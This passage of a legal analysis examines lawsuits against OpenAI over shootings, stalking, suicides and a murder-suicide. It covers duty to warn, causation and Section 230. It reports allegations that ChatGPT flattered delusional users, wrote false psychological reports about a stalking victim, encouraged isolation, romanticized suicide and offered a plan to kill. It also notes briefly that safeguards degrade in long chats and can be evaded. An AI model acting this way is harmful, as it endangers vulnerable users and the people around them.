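The plaintiffs accept that outline but dispute what the reviewers concluded. According to Edelson PC (2026), which represents several of the families, the complaints allege that a specialized safety team found a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people and urged the company's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the leaders overruled the team. McIntyre describes the plaintiffs' claim as involving two employees who had reviewed the account. Mother Jones (2026) reports a debate among a group of staffers, which could mean they disagreed. The reviewers' notes and messages from June 2025 should show who recommended what.

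If the notes support the plaintiffs, OpenAI's decision would look more like a choice about when to report danger than a failure to notice it. OpenAI's threshold was also higher than California's rule for therapists, which requires a serious danger but not an imminent one. The plaintiffs would still face the problem in *Thompson* if the chats identified no particular victim. They could argue that the *Thompson* court was worried about warning a whole neighborhood, whereas they wanted OpenAI to make one call to the police.

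O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current rules. She wrote that it had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago" because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Her letter is dated February 26, 2026, 16 days after the shooting, so the change may have come first. If so, the federal rule against using later safety changes to prove fault would not apply, and the plaintiffs could ask why OpenAI didn't apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. OpenAI could respond that reopening every old case would have taken a great deal of work.

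Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police, and The Canadian Press quotes him as saying he is "deeply sorry". The apology is weak evidence that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them, because people can regret a decision that broke no legal duty.

Families filed seven suits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued later that month. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. No court has tested that claim.

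OpenAI first argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death law could leave some families with very little. On November 18, OpenAI asked Judge Corley to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police.

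Even after Corley's order takes effect, the public may not see some of the conversations that triggered the flag, because the order withholds those about weapons for now.

### *Doe v. OpenAI*

The suit by a woman using the name Jane Doe differs from the shooting cases because she was an identifiable target and had told OpenAI so. These are allegations from Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

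After months of heavy ChatGPT use, Doe's former boyfriend came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that a trillion-dollar industry felt threatened. Doe urged him to see a professional, but ChatGPT told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". It also produced dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

In late August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down. He appealed, and the company upheld the ban after what it called a careful review. The next day it restored his access and apologized for the inconvenience. According to Bloomberg Law, the complaint alleges that a human member of the safety team reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and decided the suspension was a mistake.

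Doe learned of the ban only because the user blind-copied her on his emails with OpenAI. Her best early evidence of what the company knew therefore came from those emails, and his chats might not have mentioned the ban. Soon after getting his account back, he sent OpenAI's safety staff one of the reports about her and called it scientific research.

On November 13, 2025, Doe sent OpenAI a notice of abuse that named him as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing more and saw no sign that the company had acted. His threats got worse, and he sent her a screenshot showing a chat titled "Violence list expansion".

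In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On April 8 the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him there from jail. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI the same day and sued on April 9.

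OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. This is hard to reconcile with its November reply to her, unless "the situation" meant his release. Her lawyers write that OpenAI agreed to suspend the account only after they told it they were going to court.

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the man's chats by April 17. Doe had also asked him to make OpenAI warn the police and any other potential victims, but Bloomberg Law's report on the order mentions only the account and the chats. Kahn did not have to decide whether OpenAI had already owed her a duty. For a temporary order, a California judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and locking one account does OpenAI almost no harm.

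Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI helped create the danger by producing the reports and by restoring the account of a man it had banned. This argument does not depend on a comparison with therapists. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) also includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which more often involves someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. This seems a better approach than relying on *Tarasoff*, because it concerns what OpenAI did as well as what it failed to do.

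The flag alone doesn't show that OpenAI knew he might hurt Doe. "Mass Casualty Weapons" describes a danger to the public, and automated flags are often wrong. If the reviewer saw messages naming her, the company had much more specific information. The chats should show whether such messages existed by August, and the review notes may show whether the reviewer read them. OpenAI could no longer say it was unaware of her after November 13.

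She also brings product liability claims for failure to warn, along with claims about design (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). California allows bystanders to bring strict liability claims, so she did not have to be a ChatGPT user to sue. But a notice to her stalker that the chatbot flatters people would probably have helped her little. She needed someone to tell her that he was writing about her, and that kind of warning is closer to the duty in *Tarasoff* than to a product label.

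### What a duty to report would cost

A broad duty to report dangerous users would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would attack someone after discussing it with the chatbot, and software flags 90% of them along with 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 90,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be wrong. If human reviewers then cleared 95% of the harmless people and kept 90% of the dangerous ones, 810 dangerous people and about 4,500 harmless ones would remain. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how human review could remove most false alarms and still leave most reports about harmless people.

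A false report can do harm. Police may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of someone in a mental health crisis who panics when they knock. In some countries, giving the police a user's private conversations could be more dangerous than anything the user wrote. O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI was trying to protect users' privacy and also to act when public safety required it.

People may also stop confiding violent thoughts if they expect the company to report them, which would leave the chatbot no chance to dissuade them. Psychiatrists raised the same objection to *Tarasoff*. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One comparison of states isn't conclusive, and people may not treat a chatbot as they would a therapist,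 but the estimate is a reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence.

Privacy law leaves some room for warnings. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, it lets a provider disclose messages to the government when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The exception doesn't cover giving messages to a private person such as Doe, but the company could probably warn her without sending her the chats.

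A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. It could apply only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious threat to an identifiable person, or when a likely victim has contacted the company with evidence. OpenAI would not have to search every conversation for threats, and Doe could still have a strong claim.

But a duty that begins when an employee reads a chat gives companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, or to tell them not to write down their opinions. Courts could reduce that incentive by also asking what a reasonable company would have found, as *Tarasoff* did for therapists, though no profession has yet set standards for reviewing chats. A legislature could set the threshold in advance and protect companies that report in good faith. Canada introduced a bill in June 2026 that would hold chatbot providers liable for harms (McLauchlan, 2026, *OpenAI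 sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*).

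## Causation and the user's own conduct

A family that proves a chatbot was defective, or that its maker was careless, must also prove that this fault caused the death. Causation covers several legal questions that are easier to separate in a simpler accident.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Lena, a hiker, that a closed trail is open. She sets off, and a rotten footbridge collapses under her. If she had already decided to go, the answer didn't contribute to her fall. If she relied on it, the company may still dispute whether it could have foreseen the accident, though trails often close because they are dangerous. If she climbed over a locked gate with a warning sign, the company could argue that her own choice broke the chain of causation between the answer and the fall.

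### Substantial factor, foreseeability and superseding cause

California law calls a contributing cause a "substantial factor". The state's Supreme Court adopted this test for negligence in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a drowning case that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites in discussing the chatbot suits. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. A jury could find that depression, trouble at school and a chatbot were all substantial factors in the same death. In general, conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it.

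That condition is a particular problem for claims that a chatbot should have stepped in. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a man blamed a doctor for failing to detect his wife's cancer in time. The court required proof that she would more likely than not have survived with proper care. If an expert testified that ending a conversation would have given the user a 30% chance of survival, the family would lose that claim.

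A company can be liable without having predicted the exact events, because foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm. An unforeseeable later act can be a "superseding cause", which ends the company's liability. In California, the company has to prove this defense. The defense usually fails if the risk of the later act is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, the maker of a faulty lock can't avoid liability by pointing to the burglar's actions.

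A California statute that took effect in January 2026 stops AI developers from arguing that their software caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people were at fault.

### When suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the free act of the person who died, and therefore as an independent cause. They have made exceptions when the defendant left the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse, had custody of the person (as a psychiatric hospital does), or meant to cause severe distress.

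California's leading case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The appeals court allowed a claim for intentional harm even if the husband had understood what he was doing. It kept the traditional rule for negligence, under which a defendant's conduct is not the legal cause of a suicide if the person understood the act and could control it. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a federal appeals court applied that rule against the family of a 14-year-old who killed himself after a vice principal threatened to punish him for leaving school to join a protest.

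This rule could hurt the families with the most detailed transcripts, because a user who discusses his reasons for weeks and drafts farewell letters seems to have had time to reflect. His family could respond that an illness can distort judgment for weeks, but they would need a psychiatrist to support that. They may do better to argue that the suicide was foreseeable. Developers add safeguards for suicidal conversations because users might kill themselves, so it is hard to call a suicide unforeseeable when those safeguards fail. It is also unclear how far *Tate* limits strict liability for a defective product.

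OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The case is more useful against a claim that ChatGPT failed to get a user help than against a claim that it encouraged the user to die.

### From the transcript to the death

Zane Shamblin's parents allege a fairly typical chain of events. According to McGuireWoods, they say that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people, that the isolation made him dependent on the chatbot and severely depressed, and that he died after a four-hour conversation in which it romanticized suicide. A family needs evidence for each step to prove a chain like this.

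| Step | What the transcript can show | What else the family needs |
|---|---|---|
| The user read the replies | His responses to them | Device data showing who was using the app and when |
| The replies changed what he believed or wanted | How his messages changed | Friends, texts to other people, diaries, a psychiatrist |
| The defect produced those replies | The wording of the replies | Tests of the model without the disputed feature |
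| The change led to his death | The last conversation and its timing | Medical records, and witnesses from his last days |
| He would otherwise have lived | Plans, hopes and hesitation | His history of attempts and treatment, other pressures, expert opinion |

Third, the family has to show that the defect itself caused the death, not just that talking to ChatGPT did. For example, if the alleged defect is the memory feature, and ChatGPT would have written the same replies without it, the feature didn't cause the death, however badly it was designed.

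Device data can also change the interpretation of a conversation. Four hours of messages might mean that the user paid close attention throughout, or that he kept putting down his phone to talk to his brother. If he was talking to his brother, what the brother said could also bear on causation.

For the last two steps, an expert might conduct a psychological autopsy, which means interviewing people who knew the dead person and reviewing records to reconstruct his state of mind. An obvious weakness of this method in a lawsuit is that relatives already know how he died, and many have come to blame the chatbot.

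The lawyers who asked for coordination clearly don't expect the chats to be enough evidence. In their petition, which the San Francisco Superior Court granted in February 2026, they estimated that the first eight cases would need testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The petition attributes all five deaths to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". That is not a standard psychiatric diagnosis, and it is an odd description of Adam Raine, whose family mainly describes despair. Experts will have to say what was wrong with each person.

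### What clinical and experimental research can prove

Experts must address both general causation (whether chatbots can cause this kind of harm) and individual causation (whether one did so here). Drug research provides an example of good evidence on the first question. In 2004, US regulators pooled 24 antidepressant trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on a placebo, and no one in the trials died by suicide. Because the trials assigned patients at random, the difference is strong evidence of general causation.

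Experts sometimes use such figures to estimate the chance that a drug caused one patient's reaction:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

The drugs doubled the risk, so the probability that they caused the patient's harm is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 50%, just short of "more likely than not". The patient's own history can raise or lower that probability.

There are no comparable figures for chatbots. No published trial appears to have tested whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, and researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to use a chatbot that encourages suicide.

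The closest evidence on causation comes from experiments on beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o, the model in most of the ChatGPT suits, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue for or against the theory. It increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it, though a later corrective conversation reversed the increase. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' political views more extreme and made participants more certain of them.

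An expert could fairly cite these experiments to show that a chatbot can strengthen a doubtful belief within minutes. But political opinions are not delusions, and Costello's model was following instructions to persuade.

Evidence about patients is more relevant but much weaker. Søren Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. The study had no comparison group, and doctors don't always ask about chatbots, so these figures can't show how often such harm occurs or whether chatbots caused it.

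Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors had her chat logs, in which the chatbot assured her she wasn't crazy. She had also been taking a prescription stimulant and going without sleep, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults in 2025. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The trial did not measure delusions or suicidal thinking.

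Chatbots can also help. In a trial of 210 adults published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among depressed users, significantly more than in the control group. OpenAI could cite this against a claim that chatbots are inherently harmful. Families could respond that Therabot was built for people in distress and staff monitored its messages, which supports their argument that design matters.

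The petition goes well beyond this research when it claims that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". An expert has a better basis for saying that a chatbot can worsen an existing delusion. Judges can exclude expert opinions that rest on too little evidence, so a family may lose its case on causation before the jury reads any of the chats.

### Earlier illness and other pressures

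In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI relies heavily on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which it listed among "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says he told the chatbot about a medication that can worsen suicidal thoughts. If so, his medical records matter a great deal, because the drug would be a competing explanation for his decline.

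An earlier illness doesn't excuse a defendant who made it worse. Under a long-standing rule, defendants must take their victims as they find them, so they are liable even if a healthier person would not have been harmed. A suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* takes this approach, alleging that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions. He has to separate the worsening from the illness he already had, because he can recover damages only for the worsening.

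A company that argues a suicidal user would have died anyway also has to account for how many suicidal people survive. A 2002 review of 90 studies by David Owens and colleagues suggests that only about 7% of people who receive hospital treatment for self-harm later die by suicide. The risk is higher soon after an attempt, so the figure may be too low for someone like Adam, who allegedly reported four attempts in two weeks. But the figure is still a good reason not to treat his death as inevitable.

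The same message can weaken a family's case on causation and strengthen it on foreseeability. If a user writes, "I've had these thoughts for years," the company can argue that his illness began long before the chats. The family can argue that the message gave the company's software clear notice of his vulnerability, which made the danger easier to foresee from then on. The date of the message matters because a disclosure in the first week makes months of careless replies look worse, while one on the last night leaves little time to act on it.

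### Misuse, terms of use and shared fault

OpenAI also blames how Adam used the product. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". According to *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the company points out that its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit queries about self-harm. Silberling reports that OpenAI also claims he circumvented safety features.

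A user's breaking a rule doesn't necessarily cause the harm that follows. If Adam's parents would have readily agreed to let him use a homework tool, their missing consent made no difference. In a product liability claim, California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the company to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should count as the sole cause. It is not extraordinary for a distressed teenager to confide in a chatbot that is available all night.

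The company has a better argument when the user evaded its safeguards. A user who repeatedly works around refusals seems determined and might have found the same information elsewhere. That could defeat a claim based only on information about methods. The argument is weaker against a claim that ChatGPT encouraged him or discouraged him from telling his mother, because a search engine would not have done that. Evasion is also foreseeable, since developers routinely test for it. In Adam's case, the company also has to explain why ChatGPT suggested the fictional explanation he later used.

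Jay Edelson, who founded the family's law firm, responded that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way its makers had programmed it to act. OpenAI's account of its safeguards partly supports him. Daily Journal quotes the company's statement that the safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges, so that ChatGPT might first suggest a hotline and many messages later give an answer that "goes against our safeguards". A user can trigger that failure just by continuing to talk. OpenAI published the statement after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company could foresee before then.

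Even if misuse is not a complete defense, it can reduce what the company pays. California juries divide fault by percentage in both negligence and strict liability cases. If a jury valued a family's losses at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the family would recover $7 million. Jurors would compare a teenager's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of the same age. OpenAI could also ask jurors to assign a share of the fault to the parents, though the request might anger the jurors.

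Some courts don't let defendants who had a duty to prevent a person's self-harm blame that person for it. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let hospital staff reduce their liability by blaming a patient who had harmed herself in their care. Families could ask a California judge to follow *Cowan*, but unlike the hospital, OpenAI did not have physical custody of ChatGPT's users.

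### The Soelberg case

The claims over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother rest on the same chats but require different arguments. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, describes a married father of two whose mental health began to decline in 2018, with a divorce, unsafe drinking and suicidal behavior. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the estate's allegations that ChatGPT told him he had uncovered a plot to stage a fake alien invasion, that his friends were trying to kill him, and that his mother had tried to kill him.

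His lawyers write that ChatGPT built a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". OpenAI could quote that phrase to argue that the illness came first. The lawyers can accept that he was vulnerable and still argue that ChatGPT gave him his most dangerous belief, that his mother was an enemy.

One message on the firm's website could help either side. Soelberg wrote that he "kept resisting" ChatGPT's description of him as a genius with supernatural powers of observation. ChatGPT then told him that he noticed what almost everyone else misses. His estate could argue this suggests that the flattery came from ChatGPT and wore down his doubts. OpenAI could point out that he also attributed his gift to God, which suggests he had grandiose beliefs of his own. It could also argue that his doubts show he could still exercise judgment. Earlier messages should show who first called him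 a genius.

The suicide rule does not apply to the claim by Suzanne Adams's estate, because she did nothing to cause her own death. But her son, Soelberg, killed her after the chats, so OpenAI will call his crime a superseding cause. Someone who believes his mother is trying to kill him may well attack her, which makes violence easier to foresee. But most people with such delusions never kill anyone, and the publicly available chats contain no plan to do so. Even if the estate wins, a California jury could assign much of the fault to Soelberg, and OpenAI would owe only its percentage of the damages for noneconomic losses, such as the loss of love and companionship.

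For his suicide, the exception for people who can't understand or control the act fits psychosis better than it fits long-considered despair. But he killed his mother first, so he may have killed himself because of the delusion or because he realized what he had done. His estate could argue that the delusion led to both deaths, but it would need a psychiatrist's testimony and evidence about his last hours.

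His crime may also prevent his estate from recovering any damages. California bars negligence damages for injuries that result from the injured person's own felony, but only if that person was convicted, and he died before he could be tried. Both deaths occurred in Connecticut, so the court may have to decide which state's law applies.

A drug case suggests that a jury might accept the estate's argument. In *Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham* (2001), relatives of Donald Schell claimed that the antidepressant Paxil led him to kill three members of his family and then himself, two days after he started taking it. After hearing experts on both general and individual causation, a Wyoming jury assigned 80% of the fault to the manufacturer and 20% to Schell. Soelberg's estate will have much less research to offer but, unlike the Schell family, it has a record of what the chatbot told him.

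Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then gave her a "personalized plan" to kill him and avoid punishment. The alleged plan connects the chats to the crime more directly than anything public in Soelberg's case. But someone who wants to avoid punishment probably understands that the act is wrong, so a jury may blame her more.

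### The Habib case

Mathias Habib's family alleges that he had no history that could explain his death. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law describe the 15-year-old as healthy and near the top of his class, and say that police found no family or emotional cause. According to the lawsuit, as reported by the San Francisco Focal, Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. After he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT allegedly became a kind of philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted. The lawsuit alleges that he asked ChatGPT in late March 2026 whether he should kill himself, and that on April 22 it helped him schedule posts to appear after his death.

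The lack of a known history removes the explanation OpenAI uses in *Raine*, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the death. A US government study of suicides in 27 states in 2015 found that 54% of the people who died had no known mental health condition. Some had undiagnosed conditions, and others had been through a crisis at home, at school or in a relationship. The police finding helps the family, but police may not look as hard for other causes as a company defending a lawsuit will.

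His interest in dark philosophy might also have been an early sign of distress, so the lawyers need to know what he was reading, watching and writing to friends before the chats changed. His father says he was not worried, which is some evidence that nothing seemed wrong, though teenagers can hide a great deal. On the back of one painting, Mathias wrote that "the flourishing mind" suffers in the presence of man. His father says "flourishing" was one of two words that came up repeatedly in the chats. If Mathias made the painting after the word began appearing there, that would suggest the conversations influenced how he thought, but if he made it earlier, the idea may have been his own.

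The replies after late March are the easiest to criticize, because by then he had told ChatGPT that he was suicidal, but they can't have caused suicidal thoughts he already had. The earlier philosophical replies might have, but a company could more plausibly say that it didn't foresee a death from a discussion of Stoicism. The family's best argument is probably that the early replies contributed to his despair and the later ones failed to challenge it or made it worse. For the later period, *Bromme* would require evidence that a better response would probably have saved him. His father could testify about what he would have done if someone had alerted him.

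### Claims based on the crime of aiding suicide

Section 401 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. The coordination petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted lists four early ChatGPT cases that rely on this section (*Shamblin*, *Lacey*, *Enneking* and *Fox*), and Tech Justice Law makes similar allegations in its October 2026 suits. The families in these civil cases want to use a violation of section 401 to establish that OpenAI was negligent, but they would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

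A transcript may contain words that would be strong evidence of encouragement if a person had written them. But section 401 requires a deliberate act by a "person", which can include a corporation but not software. A corporation's intent comes from the people who act for it, and probably nobody at OpenAI saw the replies before the user did.

According to McGuireWoods, Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI deliberately aided suicide through the way it designed ChatGPT. Engineers may well have wanted users to feel attached and keep talking, but that doesn't show they wanted anyone to die. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a suit over a young man's suicide after he listened to Ozzy Osbourne's music, a California appeals court read section 401 of the state's Penal Code as requiring intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. It would be hard to show that a general design decision,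 made before anyone at the company knew the user existed, meets that requirement. The claim would be stronger if an employee had read the conversation and let ChatGPT keep encouraging suicide, but even then the employee might only have been careless.

If a family could prove intent, it would establish more than negligence. It could also overcome the traditional rule, because *Tate* allows liability for intentional harm even when the person understood that their act was suicide.

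The Shamblins also rely on California's involuntary manslaughter law, which requires criminal negligence, a reckless disregard for life, but no intent to kill. That avoids the hardest part of section 401, though they must still show that people at OpenAI acted recklessly. Prosecutors in Massachusetts used a similar charge against Michelle Carter, who was 17 when she urged her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. He stopped partway through, and she told him to continue. The judge who convicted her in 2017 found that he broke the chain of causation when he stopped, and that her instruction then caused his death. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The case shows that words alone can be a legal cause of suicide, but Carter knew what was happening when she gave the instruction.

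## The Section 230 defense

Even if a family can prove a defect and causation, Section 230 may bar the claim. This provision of a 1996 federal law shields online services from liability as the publisher of content that others provide. A newspaper can be liable for a libelous letter it prints, but Facebook generally isn't liable for a libelous post by one of its users. Whether a chatbot company gets the same protection depends mainly on who counts as the author of the chatbot's replies.

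### The statute and the three-part test

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an interactive computer service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The section also overrides conflicting state law, so it can defeat negligence and product liability claims.

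The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, turned these words into a test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Under the test, Section 230 protects a defendant that (1) provides or uses an interactive computer service and (2) faces a claim that treats it as the publisher or speaker (3) of information that another content provider supplied. Cecilia Barnes sued after her former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs and Yahoo left them up despite an employee's promise to deal with them. She lost her negligence claim because deciding whether to remove a post is what publishers do, but the court let her pursue a claim based on the employee's promise.

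A company must establish all three parts of the Section 230 defense, so a family only has to defeat one. ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI probably all satisfy the first, which covers almost any service that lets many people connect to a server.

The second part depends on the claim. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit asked what legal duty the plaintiff was relying on, and whether the company could meet it without monitoring or removing other people's content. A claim that ChatGPT should not have written a particular sentence treats OpenAI as a speaker, but a claim that OpenAI should have checked the user's age probably doesn't.

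A chatbot differs most from a social network on the third part, whether someone else provided the reply. The Ninth Circuit's answers will bind the federal judges in *Lyons* and *Gavalas*. Judge Schulman, in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, does not have to follow them, though California courts often find Ninth Circuit decisions persuasive.

### Whether the company is an author of the reply

Families will rely on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it filtered listings by their answers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site for this information because the site had helped develop it. Section 230 still protected the site for what users wrote in an open comment box.

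The judges asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. They gave the example of a message saying that someone did *not* steal a piece of art. A website that corrects its spelling is still protected, but one that deletes the word "not" is responsible for the accusation.

A chatbot company does far more than write a questionnaire, because its model produces every word of a reply. The words "in part" also mean that the user's contribution doesn't protect the company if the company contributed to the harmful part too. The company also can't easily argue that the chatbot is the other content provider, because the definition covers only a "person or entity".

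Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it would not be a defense when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to *Reason*. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* notes that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a hearing. Neither remark binds a court, and a legislator's opinion 27 years after the law passed is weak evidence of what Congress meant.

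The companies' best argument comes from another definition in the statute, which extends the term "interactive computer service" to providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or reorganize and translate it. Congress therefore expected protected services to process other people's text. OpenAI could argue that its model does the same on a larger scale, recombining what it learned from billions of pages to respond to a user's prompt. It could also call the model a neutral tool that processes every prompt the same way.

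But that definition identifies who can claim immunity, not who wrote a particular sentence. The argument would also mean that almost nobody is an author, since people learn to write from other people's words too. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was a content provider of the dossiers it sold about people. If compiling a dossier counts as creating content, composing a new sentence should as well.

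The closest ruling so far concerns advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), victims of a stock fraud sued Meta over ads that its AI tools had allegedly helped scammers write. Judge Richard Seeborg, who also has the *Lyons* case against OpenAI, cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an ad offering 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that ad and others with new sales pitches, including one aimed at people tired of living paycheck to paycheck. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written the scam ads without the scammers' ideas, but wrote that their "language is still the creation of Meta".

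The same reasoning would largely answer the argument that a user's prompt makes the user the author of the reply. Reuters compared the request with the result to show what the tool had added, and a transcript allows the same comparison for every message.

Seeborg assumed the allegations were true and treated Meta's role as a factual dispute. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he dismissed the case in June. If Meta had helped write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements, and federal securities law barred the plaintiffs from bringing that claim under state law. Families suing over chatbots face a similar trade-off. The more clearly a reply is the company's own creation, the easier it is for the company to call it protected speech under the First Amendment.

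### Four kinds of output

Authorship can vary within a single conversation. Suppose a health blog recommends giving newborns honey to help them sleep, which is dangerous because honey can cause botulism in babies. A chatbot could repeat that advice or write its own, and different records would show which it did.

| Output | Likely author of the harmful part | Evidence in the transcript | Evidence in the server log |
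|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted web page | The page's author | Quotation marks and a link | The page's text as the model received it |
| Summary of a page | The page's author, or the company if the summary changed the meaning | The summary and any links | The source text, for comparison |
| Original reply to a distressed user | The company | The user's request and the reply | System instructions, memories and any fixed text |
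| Line from a character another user designed | The company, the designer or both | The line and the messages before it | The character's definition and any edits |

If the chatbot quotes a blog exactly, the company has a strong Section 230 defense. The blog may change after the chat, so the copy in the server log is better evidence than the live page. If the quoted sentence is not in that copy, the model probably made it up.

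The parents could argue that choosing this page was the company's own act. The Ninth Circuit has generally treated choices like that as publishing. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The court held that Section 230 did not cover an algorithm that had recommended a dangerous challenge video to a child.

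When a chatbot faithfully summarizes a blog post, the wording is new but the dangerous advice is still the blogger's, so the defense is reasonable. The company would probably lose that protection if the blog warned that honey is *not* safe for newborns and the summary left out "not", which is almost exactly the example in *Roommates.com*.

In 2026, a Munich court considered a similar error in Google's AI search summaries, which had linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. Techdirt's *liability* reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. The judges were not applying Section 230, but their comparison of the summaries with the linked sources is still useful because they found that the sources did not contain the connections the summaries made.

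Suppose a user writes that his friends wouldn't miss him, and the chatbot replies that it is the only one who really understands him. Nobody else supplied that sentence. The server log won't link it to a page in the training data, because a model doesn't normally look up training documents as it writes. An expert could identify a source only if the reply reproduced a distinctive passage.

The user may still be the author of some text in the chatbot's replies. A letter he drafted remains his if he asks the chatbot only to correct the spelling. But if the chatbot offers to write the letter, he is not the author of the offer or any new sentences. The *Raine* complaint alleges such an offer, so the order of the messages matters for Section 230 as well as causation.

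Among chatbot replies that no one outside the company wrote word for word, the Section 230 defense is strongest for those from a character designed by another user. On Character.AI, the designer can write a greeting that opens the chat, and this greeting is much like an ordinary user's post. The model writes the later lines by following the designer's definition of the character.

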